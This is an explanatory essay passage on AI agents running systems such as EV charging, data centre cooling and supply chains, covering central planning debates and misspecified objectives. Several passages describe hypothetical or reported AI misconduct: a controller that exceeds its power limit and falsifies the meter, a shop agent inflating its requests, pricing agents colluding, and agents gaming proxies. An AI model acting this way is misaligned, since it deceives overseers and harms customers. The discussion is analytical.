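The penalty for undercharging the cars was $1 million per kilowatt-hour, so that the solver would charge them as fully as possible before saving money. Because every cost and limit in the problem is linear, a solver can find a schedule and prove that no better one exists. A language model that writes the schedule itself generates one number after another, and nothing in that process keeps the numbers within the site's limit.

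The researchers tested both approaches on 20 days of real charging records. The solver's schedules fully met 71% of charging requests, the most possible under a 50-kilowatt limit. Working alone, GPT-4o met 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 28%. GPT-4o's schedules also broke the limit, with an average peak of 77 kilowatts. The models' schedules had lower electricity bills because they delivered less energy. GPT-4o's cost $95 a day and Claude's cost $63, compared with $101 for the solver's. Judging by cost alone would therefore favour Claude's schedules, which met the fewest requests.

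When the same models passed the problem to the solver, they reproduced its results on all 20 days. This took about 30 seconds, while the solver alone needed less than one second. But the agent made the solver easier to use, because a site manager could describe the cars in ordinary language, or ask what would happen if a charger broke, without preparing the data by hand.

Newer models also need a simulator to get the physics of a grid right. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to calculate the flows on a grid with 118 connection points without using one. In its answers, the power arriving at each point and the power leaving it differed by 83 megawatts on average, although physically the two must be equal. When the model used the simulator, the difference almost vanished.

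Rojas and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and a separate check confirmed that it is within the limits. This rule is sensible but can't catch every error. If an agent records a 6 p.m. departure as 6 a.m., the solver will plan the car's schedule around the wrong time, and the schedule will pass every check based on the same data. The agent's reading of the request therefore needs to be checked separately, perhaps by having the manager review the times it recorded.

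For some tasks, such as forecasting wind power, no solver can supply the right answer. Rojas and colleagues found that, for forecasts 48 hours ahead, the best language-model set-up had an average error score of 241 kilowatts, compared with 316 for a conventional neural network. At six hours, the conventional network did better, with 204 against 244. The best set-up at 48 hours also received wind-speed data for the period it had to predict, so its advantage may come as much from the data as from the model.

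As models improve, they may rely less on ready-made solvers because they can write their own. But in Baek's experiment, even a model that matched the specialists did so by writing an algorithm to do the calculations.

### Google's data centres

The results described so far come from simulations and recorded data. Google has long used AI to control real equipment, starting with the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool its data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings how different settings affected energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject settings that would break operating limits. People then reviewed the system's recommendations and carried them out.

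Engineers tested the system in a working data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. Energy use fell when the recommendations were on and rose again when they were off, which is good evidence that they caused the savings. Cooling energy fell by 40%, which cut the site's total overhead (all the energy it used beyond what its computers needed) by 15%. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, the saving would be about 2 units.

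Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out and asked whether the system could do it for them, and by 2018 it could. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the ones expected to use the least energy. Over nine months, its improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. The baseline was performance before the AI took control, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain.

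The operators kept a great deal of control:

- They set safety limits, and the AI had to choose actions within them.
- The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence.
- A local control system at each data centre checked every instruction against its own limits.
- Operators could override the AI or return to the old rules at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability.

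In both cases, the AI beat experienced operators and the rules they used, at a company that had already spent years reducing its energy use. That is a harder test than beating students at a game. But neither account compares the system with a good conventional optimiser, and both systems were neural networks built for one job, not general-purpose agents.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses language models to write algorithms. It helped with a different problem, deciding which of Google's machines should run which jobs. A few jobs might fill a machine's memory while most of its processors sit idle, a kind of waste that VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". A better scheduler would pair jobs that need a lot of memory with jobs that need a lot of processing.

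In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the models build on the most promising ones. The scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 Google had used it for more than a year.

Google DeepMind doesn't name the baseline for the 0.7%, though it was presumably the scheduling method already in use. Google also has a commercial interest in the figure, which Google Cloud uses to market AlphaEvolve to customers. Even so, more than a year of use across a fleet that size is stronger evidence than a short trial. Here too the AI wrote the rule, and conventional software applies it. Google chose a rule in readable code partly because engineers can predict what it will do and fix it if something goes wrong.

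Cooling and job scheduling suit this kind of optimisation because one company owns all the equipment and can measure the result within minutes or hours. It can test a change on a small part of the system and go back to the old method if the change fails. A national power grid has fewer of these advantages. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is nevertheless funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

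### Systems with rival interests

Google can decide for itself what counts as an improvement in its data centres. In a supply chain of separate companies, interests conflict because the wholesaler's income is the retailer's expense. The Beer Game avoids this conflict by giving all four players the same goal. In a real chain, a retailer's agent could cut the retailer's costs by holding almost no stock and demanding urgent deliveries. The wholesaler would then have to hold more stock, and the chain's total costs could rise even as the retailer reported a success.

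Companies may also refuse to share the information that helped the agents in the Beer Game. A retailer that reveals its sales every week also shows its supplier how badly it needs the next delivery, and the supplier might respond by raising the price. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* notes that negotiation between agents can reduce the bullwhip effect, but the companies would still have to agree on how to divide the savings from smoother orders.

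Agents might also cooperate at the customers' expense. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain for testing agents, has rules that distinguish sharing information to reduce the bullwhip effect from making side deals that hurt customers. The paper cites experiments in which pricing agents, including some that run on language models, learned to collude. Judged by sellers' profits, those agents might look better than the people they replaced, even though customers would be paying higher prices.

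None of the experiments above put agents in charge of a real system shared by independent companies. The gains at Google are therefore weak evidence for the claim that agents could run whole supply chains or markets. Before anyone could test that claim, the companies involved would themselves have to agree on whose costs to count, however good the model was.

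## When does control from one centre beat control spread among many?

Even if the companies in a supply chain agreed on whose costs to count, they would still have to choose between one controller that sets every order and separate agents that each set their own. Economists have argued about this choice since the early twentieth century, mostly for whole economies, but their arguments apply just as well to a power grid or a chain of warehouses.

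### What a central controller needs

A controller that assigns a route to every car in a city will reliably do better than drivers choosing their own routes only if six assumptions are at least roughly true.

- *The controller can measure the state of the system.* It knows how many cars are on each road and how much each road slows down as it fills.
- *Information travels in time.* News of a crash reaches the controller, and new routes reach the drivers, before they pass the last turning.
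- *People agree on the objective.* The lowest average journey time may require long detours for a few drivers, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.
- *A computer can find a good plan quickly enough.* The number of possible combinations of routes grows enormously with the number of cars.
- *Drivers carry out the plan.* A route has no effect if the driver ignores it.
- *People don't change their behaviour to exploit the controller.* If it gives faster routes to drivers who report an emergency, more drivers will report emergencies.

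Google's cooling system came close to meeting all six assumptions, partly because its data came from equipment and not from people with a reason to misreport it. Few systems fit so well, but the assumptions don't have to hold perfectly. Drivers who choose for themselves also make mistakes and rely on old information, so a central controller does better as long as its errors do less harm than the drivers' lack of coordination.

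### Two roads

In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) calculates how much time drivers lose when nobody coordinates them, using an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half use it and an hour if all do.

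The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it is faster if anybody stays off it. Every driver therefore chooses it, and every journey takes an hour. If a controller instead sent a share *x* of the drivers down the narrow road, the average journey in hours would be

average = *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1.

The average journey time is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the rest take an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody has a longer journey than before, but the drivers on the wide road could save time by switching, so they will switch unless something stops them.

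Better navigation agents wouldn't solve this problem if each one served a single driver. Every driver already makes the best choice given what the others do, and a cleverer agent would make the same choice.

Total travel time here is 1 under selfish choice and 0.75 under the best plan, a ratio of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic. In such networks, even a perfect controller could cut total travel time by at most a quarter, and a real controller's mistakes and the cost of its sensors and software would offset some of that benefit.

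The bound no longer holds when congestion builds up suddenly. Suppose the time on the narrow road is *x*¹⁰, so that the road stays fast until nearly everybody uses it. Selfish drivers still all take an hour. The best plan diverts about 21% of them to the wide road and cuts the average journey to 0.28 hours, so the average journey under selfish choice is about 3.5 times as long. With higher powers, this ratio can grow without limit. Delays follow roughly this pattern on a server that runs well until it is almost full and then stalls, so central coordination is worth much more there than on a road that slows down gradually.

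Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that if travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, the total travel time of selfish drivers is never more than that of the best plan for twice as much traffic. This suggests that spare capacity can sometimes substitute for a controller.

Extra capacity in the wrong place can make things worse, however. In Braess's paradox, two routes each combine one narrow road with one wide road. Drivers split evenly between the routes and take an hour and a half. A new shortcut, which takes no time to cross, then lets them use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. They all take it, and every journey now takes two hours. A planner could restore the shorter journeys by closing the shortcut, but no single driver can do so by avoiding it.

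All these results measure only the loss from poor coordination, on the assumption that the planner knows exactly how every road responds to traffic. Critics of central planning have mostly attacked assumptions of this kind.

### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a state that owned every mine, factory and machine could not plan production rationally. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no market prices. His example is a proposed railway, which would make some goods cheaper to transport but would take iron, coal, machinery and labour to build. Planners could list the tonnes and hours required, but without prices they would have no common unit for adding up the costs and comparing them with the savings.

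Mises allowed for two exceptions. A household can manage without prices because one person can oversee everything it makes. An economy in which nothing changed could also keep repeating a plan that had worked, though no such economy exists.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of the essay describes the scheme. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Managers of state enterprises would take these prices as given, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If factories wanted 120 tonnes of tin at the current price and mines offered only 100, the board would raise the price until the two amounts matched, without needing to know how any factory worked.

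Lange conceded a good deal in his reply. The board would own the enterprises and set prices, but managers would decide how much to produce.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. If one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but the facts never exist in "concentrated or integrated form". Each person knows some of them, such as which ship is sailing half empty, which machine is idle or where there is surplus stock for an emergency. To report such facts to a central office as statistics, people have to group items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The facts also keep changing, so Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to be free to act on them.

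That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices convey this compactly. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and buyers worldwide use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce.

Later writers often add that some knowledge is *tacit*, a word Hayek doesn't use in the essay. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, we "know more than we can tell". The owner of a half-empty ship can report the free space in a sentence, but an experienced mechanic who hears that a machine is about to fail may be unable to explain how they know.

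*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads Hayek as arguing that the nature of knowledge makes decentralisation necessary. But in his 1945 essay, Hayek also compares the two systems by how fully they use what people know, and the result depends on which kinds of knowledge matter most. On that reading, new technology could change which system is better.

Pigou's roads and Hayek's tin market lead to opposite conclusions because only the tin has a price. A buyer who takes scarce tin from somebody else has to pay more for it, but a driver who joins the narrow road pays nothing for delaying everyone on it. Decentralised control works well when the people making decisions bear the losses they impose on others. Mises himself pointed out that prices leave things out. The accounts of a proposed waterworks, for example, would not include the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled.

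### What more computing and better sensors change

Computing power almost completely overcomes one old objection to planning. The economist Wassily Leontief developed a method for calculating how much of everything an economy has to make, including the goods used up in production. Suppose mining a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal. To deliver 90 tonnes of steel to its final users, the economy has to make 100 tonnes, because making that much steel takes 50 tonnes of coal, and mining the coal uses up the other 10 tonnes of steel.

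Doing the same calculation for millions of products was once impractical. According to Yuri Maltsev's foreword to the 1990 edition of the Mises essay, the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete, consistent plan for the next year. Computers are now far more than 30,000 times faster. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper that defends planning, says even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle, but it grants that a planner might not know what to compute. In the steel example, a computer finds the 100 and the 50 instantly once it has the other numbers. But the 0.2 and the 0.5 change whenever a mine or a steelworks improves its methods, and the 90 depends on what people turn out to want.

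Sensors and databases weaken the objection about statistics. A retailer can now record the location, age and condition of every item it holds, so its head office doesn't have to work from totals. A language model can also read a driver's message about a damaged pallet, a detail that statistical tables would have left out. A model can even learn some tacit knowledge, such as how a failing machine sounds, from recordings without any explanation from the mechanic. But this depends on someone having made the recordings, and there are few recordings of rare events.

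Firms plan their own activities centrally, so economists have long asked why one big firm doesn't make everything. The usual answers include slow communication, bureaucracy and employees who avoid work. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that these limits on firm size apply more to people than to AI. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others, and designers could in principle build agents with no wish to shirk. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries.

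This is a reason to expect central control to become efficient at a larger scale, but it is theory, and Hadfield and Koh present it as a set of open questions. They also warn that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising. An agent that never shirks can still pursue the wrong goal, a problem the next section covers.

AI could also make markets work less well. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. These mistakes barely distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent, because they cancel out. But if millions of people use agents with the same bias towards one marketplace, the mistakes add up, and prices start to reflect the bias instead of what people want. Hayek's case for markets depends on informative prices, so widespread use of similar agents could weaken it even if central planners got no better.

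Sensors can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), observed that even the engineers closest to production can't say in advance how to make a given amount most cheaply. A firm finds out by trying. A central controller can run experiments too, as Google did in its data centres, but it will try only what its designers thought of or allowed. Many independent firms are likely to try a wider range of things, but they waste more effort repeating each other's failures.

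Simulations have so far done little to answer this question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 industries. The planner set output by Leontief's method, using data on customers' demand that contained errors. On a combined measure of unmet needs, inequality, pollution and eight other harms, where lower is better, the planner scored 0.10 and the markets scored 0.31 and 0.27.

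Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner used the full table of which industries supply which others, while the firms in the markets did not. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm at all. The scoring also assumed that the planner never violated anybody's rights. The result is therefore very weak evidence for planning, though it does show that the software works.

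### Prices or orders

Weitzman worked out when a centre that is uncertain about costs should give orders and when it should leave decisions to others. In his model, the centre regulates one activity and can send only one message, before it knows what production will cost. It can either order a fixed quantity or set a price and let the producer, who will learn the cost, choose the most profitable quantity. Both options are forms of central control, so the model doesn't compare planning with a free market. Only the price lets the producer's local knowledge affect how much gets made.

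With complete information, the two methods would give the same result. Without it, the expected advantage of a price over an order is approximately

advantage of the price = *s*(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²).

Here *s* is the variance of the cost shock, the part of the producer's cost per extra unit that the centre can't see. *c* is how quickly the cost of one more unit rises as output grows, and *b* is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. The price is better if the result is positive, and the order is better if it is negative.

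Suppose each extra unit is equally likely to cost $2 more or $2 less than the centre expected, which makes *s* equal to 4, and let *c* be 2. If the cost is $2 higher, a producer with a fixed order still produces the same amount. A producer facing a fixed price cuts output by one unit, because that brings the cost of the last unit down to the price. The ideal cut is 2/(*b* + *c*), which is between zero and one unit.

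| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut in output | 0.67 units | 0.40 units |
| Cut under a price | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Cut under an order | None | None |
| Loss under a price, compared with the ideal | $0.17 | $0.90 |
| Loss under an order, compared with the ideal | $0.67 | $0.40 |
| Advantage of the price | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

If the cost turns out $2 lower, output should rise instead, and the losses are the same. When *b* is 1, users hardly notice one unit more or less, so it is better to let the producer cut back when costs are high and expand when they are low. When *b* is 3, a shortfall quickly becomes serious, and users lose more from the producer's cuts than the producer saves.

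Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is a specialised ball bearing. If a factory runs short, all the machines and workers that depend on the bearing stand idle. If it makes too many, the surplus can simply be stored. An emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights is similar, because offering a price for flights might attract too few. Benefits are much flatter when users can easily switch to a substitute or buy from outside.

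The slope of costs also matters. If *c* were 0.5 instead of 2, with *b* still at 1, the price would go from $0.50 better than the order to $4 worse. When the cost of one more unit barely rises with output, a small error in the price causes a large change in quantity. At the other extreme, a factory already running at full capacity makes about the same amount under either method.

Having more producers can reverse the answer. If the work in the case that favours an order, with *b* at 3, is divided among *n* similar producers whose cost shocks are unrelated, and the slope of their combined costs stays at 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1.5/*n*. With one producer, the order is better by $0.50. With two, the price is better by $0.25, and with ten by $0.85. A single price leads producers with low costs to make more and the others to make less, without the centre knowing which is which, and these changes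 partly cancel out in the total. If all the producers' costs rise and fall together, this benefit disappears and the answer is the same as for one producer.

If better sensors cut *s* from 4 to 1, the advantage of the better method shrinks from $0.50 to about $0.13, whichever method that is. More information about costs therefore makes the choice matter less, but gives no reason to prefer orders. If a centre could update its instructions continuously and producers could respond at once, the choice would not matter at all in this model.

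Weitzman showed that an order also has an advantage over a price when costs are high at the times of greatest need. In a heatwave, for instance, some power stations become more expensive to run just as people turn on their air conditioning. At a fixed price, those stations would cut output when it is needed most.

Large firms seem to have found that giving their divisions orders often works well. Weitzman noted that companies almost never run their divisions by setting internal prices and letting each one maximise its profit. Ford and General Motors tried limited versions of this and gave them up. This doesn't show that orders would work well for whole economies, because firms may exist precisely to handle the work that markets do badly.

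### False reports and late plans

Weitzman's formula does not account for people lying to the centre. The centre usually learns about costs and needs from the people it will regulate, and they can gain by distorting what they report, whether the centre then sets prices or quantities.

Suppose a head office has 100 units of a product to share between two shops in proportion to what they request. Each shop needs 80, so if both request that amount, each gets 50. If one shop asks for 160 instead, it gets about 67 and the other gets 33. If both ask for 160, each gets 50 again, but the head office now believes they need a total of 320 units and may order far too many. An AI agent with the goal of keeping its own shop in stock might learn to inflate its requests without anybody suggesting it.

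Hayek made a similar objection to Lange's scheme, according to Kochanowicz. The board would need many inspectors to check the managers' calculations. To know whether a manager had chosen the best method, it would also have to work out what the factory could have done differently. AI could make inspection much cheaper, but an inspector who saw only the manager's own figures would still not know how cheaply the factory could have run.

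Well-designed rules can give people a reason to be honest. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives auctions as a case where information is spread among many people but one auctioneer computes the result. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two departments want the same truck for a day, and it is worth $500 to one and $300 to the other, honest bidding gives the truck to the first department for $300. Bidding $900 would not change the price that department pays, and bidding $200 would lose it the truck. But the rule doesn't protect against collusion, because if the second department agreed to bid nothing, the first would get the truck for free.

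Fines can also discourage lying. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, participants who exaggerated did worse on average than those who told the truth, because a penalty applied above a certain level of exaggeration. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that this shows only that the chosen penalty deterred the chosen lie. The result doesn't cover groups that lie together or people who stand to gain more from lying.

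Even an honest plan can fail if it takes too long to make. Weitzman considered an ideal instruction that would list the right action for every possible circumstance, and concluded that things would change enough to require a new one before anyone finished writing it. AI can write plans faster, but the speed needed depends on the system. A half-minute delay doesn't matter when an agent is scheduling a day's charging in a car park. A short circuit on a power line can do serious damage in less than one second, so equipment near the line has to disconnect it without waiting for instructions.

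### Central limits and local decisions

A centre can correct the problem on Pigou's roads without assigning routes to drivers. Roughgarden shows that selfish drivers will choose the best overall plan if each one has to account for the delay they cause everybody else as well as their own travel time. When half the drivers use the narrow road, each of them adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' journeys. A toll that drivers value at 30 minutes makes the two roads equally attractive, so traffic splits evenly and nobody gains by switching.

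Who benefits also depends on what the city does with the toll money. Drivers on the narrow road travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll equivalent to another 30, while the rest spend an hour on the wide road. If the city keeps the money, every driver is as badly off as before and the city takes the whole gain. If it shares the money equally among all the drivers, each one is left with the equivalent of a 45-minute trip. Drivers choose their own routes in both cases, but whoever sets the toll and spends the proceeds still has a great deal of control.

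To set the perfect toll, the city has to know how much traffic to expect. But *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that a planner can add delays to some roads without knowing this and still guarantee a result better than the usual worst case of 4/3, even when the added delays are counted as a loss to drivers.

Tradable permits are another way to divide the work. The centre fixes a total, such as the tonnes of pollution an industry may emit, and firms buy and sell shares of it. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply then do most of the cutting. Williams, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, found that this can be worse than giving each firm a fixed limit if the things they trade are not close substitutes. For example, permits for two separate lakes could all end up with the factories on one lake, and clean water in the other would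 not help people living beside the polluted one.

A mixed design can also have several centres. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies make their own rules and monitor each other, while higher levels set standards and settle disputes. Fernández Salguero also describes Project Cybersyn, which Chile's government attempted under President Salvador Allende. Its design avoided sending every fact and decision to the centre. Factories sent in frequent reports, statistical software picked out unusual results, and only some problems went up to a higher level, where people decided what to do. The project had serious political and material limits, and it did not show that anyone could optimise a national economy from one place.

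Several centres may use different methods side by side. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the earlier result to governments that regulate pollution separately while their emissions affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose a price when its own marginal benefit curve is less steep than its own marginal cost curve.

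*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) applies the idea of a mixed design to AI agents by proposing "steerable" markets, in which agents trade under rules and incentives that people have designed for the good of society. The car park described earlier, with 40 electric cars and a limit of 50 kilowatts, could work this way. The centre should fix the total by order, because going over the limit might cut off the power to every car. But the site's controller can't observe which drivers are in a hurry, such as one with a flight to catch, and which are staying until evening, so each driver's agent could bid for a share of the 50 kilowatts. Because a higher bid could mean a higher bill, drivers would have less reason to claim to be in a hurry when they weren't.

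## What happens when the goal is wrong or incomplete?

Letting drivers' agents bid for power would decide which cars charge first, but somebody would still have to tell the car park's controller what goal to pursue. Suppose the owner wants the most urgent cars to charge first, without damaging their batteries or causing trouble for anyone else in the building. The controller can fail to do this in four ways.

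| What goes wrong | In the car park | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proxy | Bids stand in for urgency, but a rich driver with all day to wait can outbid a nurse who is late for a shift | A better measure of urgency, such as departure times |
| Omitted value | The objective leaves out battery wear, so the controller charges at damaging speeds whenever power is cheap | A cost for battery wear |
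| Missing constraint | Nobody has told the controller to keep some power for the lifts, so the cars get all of it | A reserve that the cars can't use |
| Sound goal, forbidden means | The controller knows the 50-kilowatt limit, exceeds it and alters the meter reading | A meter that the controller can't alter |

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, as the bids do here. Bad proxies, omitted values and missing constraints are forms of misspecification, and the owner can correct them by changing the instructions. New instructions wouldn't stop a controller that falsifies the meter reading, because it is already breaking a rule it was given.

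### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss it in *Take Goodhart Seriously*.

The law holds partly because people find ways to raise the measure itself. If a call centre rewards short calls, calls will get shorter, partly because some staff will hang up on customers. But a measure can also fail when nobody manipulates it, because choosing the option with the highest score tends to favour options whose scores most overstate their value.

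Suppose an agent at a delivery company writes a set of plans, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of the plans is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The score equals the quality except in one plan in every thousand, where a data error adds between 100 and 1,000 points. If the agent compares 10 plans, the one it picks has an average quality of about 9.1. With 100 plans, the average rises to 9.4. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains an error and outscores all the accurate ones, so the average falls to 6.8. With 10,000, it is about 5, the same as choosing at random, though the winning score is typically around 900.

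A weaker planner would rarely have found the errors. More searching does harm here because the errors can be far larger than any real difference in quality. If no error were bigger than one point, the agent's chosen plan would be at most one point worse than the best available, no matter how many plans it compared.

### Speed and maintenance

An objective can also do harm when all its numbers are accurate. Suppose a bus company has 100 units of money to split between speed, *s*, and maintenance, *m*. The true value of its service is

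true value = √*s* + √*m*.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of money does less good than the one before. The company gives an agent an objective that includes only √*s*.

If the company starts with 20 units on speed and 80 on maintenance, the agent's first changes are improvements. Moving to an even split raises the score from 4.47 to 7.07 and the true value from 13.42 to 14.14. But the agent has no reason to stop there, because moving from 50/50 to 100/0 raises the score from 7.07 to 10, even though it lowers the true value from 14.14 to 10. The last unit it takes from maintenance adds only 0.05 to the score and lowers the true value by 0.95. A successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an objective is safe, because the trial may end before raising the score starts to lower the true value.

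The company could set a hard limit, such as a minimum maintenance budget, or add maintenance to the objective as a second goal.

| Instruction to the agent | Speed / maintenance | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise speed | 100 / 0 | 10.00 |
| Raise speed, but spend at least 5 on maintenance | 95 / 5 | 11.98 |
| Raise speed, but spend at least 40 on maintenance | 60 / 40 | 14.07 |
| Raise both, with maintenance at a tenth of its true weight | 99 / 1 | 10.95 |
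| Raise both, with maintenance at half its true weight | 80 / 20 | 13.42 |
| Raise both, with the true weights | 50 / 50 | 14.14 |

Neither remedy has to be exact. A minimum of 40 is 10 units below the ideal but loses almost nothing. Budgets, another kind of hard limit, also worked well in the Beer Game. But both remedies protect only what somebody thought to mention. If passengers also care that drivers get enough rest, the agent can still cut rest breaks to increase speed. And "at least 40 on maintenance" is itself a proxy, which the agent could satisfy by paying for inspections that find nothing.

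### When an incomplete goal does unlimited harm

In the bus company, the worst outcome is a true value of 10. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when the damage has no such limit.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's objective also rises with each attribute it includes, but omits at least one. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever, and each has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

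Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If any of it were left, the agent could trade it for a little more of something that counts. That isn't always a disaster, as the bus company shows. Their main theorem covers the cases that are, and it has two conditions:

- *Extremes are impossible or bad.* Pick any level of well-being, and consider all the feasible states of the world that are at least that good. These states must form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
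- *An omitted attribute can fall far enough.* For each level of well-being there is some floor low enough for the result to hold, and the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be lower than that.

When both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes true well-being down to the chosen level or below, however low that level is. This happens whichever attributes the objective includes and whichever algorithm the agent uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a converse, that if the set is not compact for some level, an agent can push some incomplete objective to its limit while well-being keeps returning to at least that level.

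The bus company meets the second condition if it can go into debt on repairs. Suppose each unit of skipped repairs frees one more unit for speed and takes one unit off the true value. At a debt of 100, the agent's score has risen from 10 to 14.1, while the true value has fallen from 10 to about −86. The true value keeps falling without limit as the debt grows.

The theorem describes an agent that never stops and a goal that nobody changes. It doesn't specify when the harm will begin, so a company can't use it to predict whether that will be next week or in ten years. Many real losses also have a limit, because a completely broken bus can't break any further, but that is only reassuring if people could tolerate the loss at that limit.

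Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the agent needs to know which attributes to leave alone, and the people who wrote the objective did not include them in it.

The other remedy is for a person to review the results at regular intervals after deployment and change the objective or switch the agent off. If the agent may waste resources, no interval is short enough to guarantee a benefit, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes resources, the person can guarantee an improvement by choosing for the objective the attributes that currently offer the most benefit for the resources they use, as long as the agent makes only small changes between reviews.

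At 20/80, an extra unit of speed is worth twice as much as an extra unit of maintenance, so "raise speed" is at first a good instruction for the bus company. A manager who reviews the split after every 10 units the agent moves can stop it at 50/50. If the agent can move 80 units before the first review, it will already have reached 100/0, and the service will be worse than at the start. Quarterly reviews are therefore a poor safeguard if the agent can rearrange a whole network in an afternoon. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with the person who corrects it.

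### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David go further, arguing from Goodhart's law that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. They begin by noting that training never makes a model satisfy its objective exactly, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the training process doesn't find the best possible solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, since nobody can write down human preferences in full.

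According to mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which Maier and colleagues build on, the effect of further optimisation depends mostly on how common extreme values are. If extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extremely good outcomes, more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, more optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. The delivery plans are an example of the harmful case, since their quality never exceeds 10 but the errors can reach 1,000. Because developers can't state the true goal mathematically, they can't measure the errors or find in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues therefore want them to leave a safety margin, either by ending training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

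Both gaps exist, but that doesn't show that the errors are extreme. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical proofs cover particular families of distributions, and they call the harmful case a plausible default, not a certainty. It is also hard to set the limit without knowing the breaking point. A limit of 10 delivery plans would have given a worse result than 100, and a limit of 10,000 would have been useless. And a limit on training doesn't control how many plans the finished agent can compare.

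A company can act on the same argument without a universal limit. It can keep one measure of success out of the agent's objective and stop optimising when that measure gets worse. The bus company, for example, could have counted breakdowns, which would have exposed the agent's cuts to maintenance. This method won't reveal harm to things that nobody measures.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

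Hospitals in the United States have already used a bad proxy for medical need on a very large scale. Many of them use commercial software to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used program that gave each patient a risk score based on their predicted future health costs. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

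The software was predicting costs, which were lower for Black patients because unequal access to care meant less was spent on treating them. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one has had $10,000 of treatment and the other only $6,000 because appointments were hard to get. A score based on cost would rank the second person as healthier.

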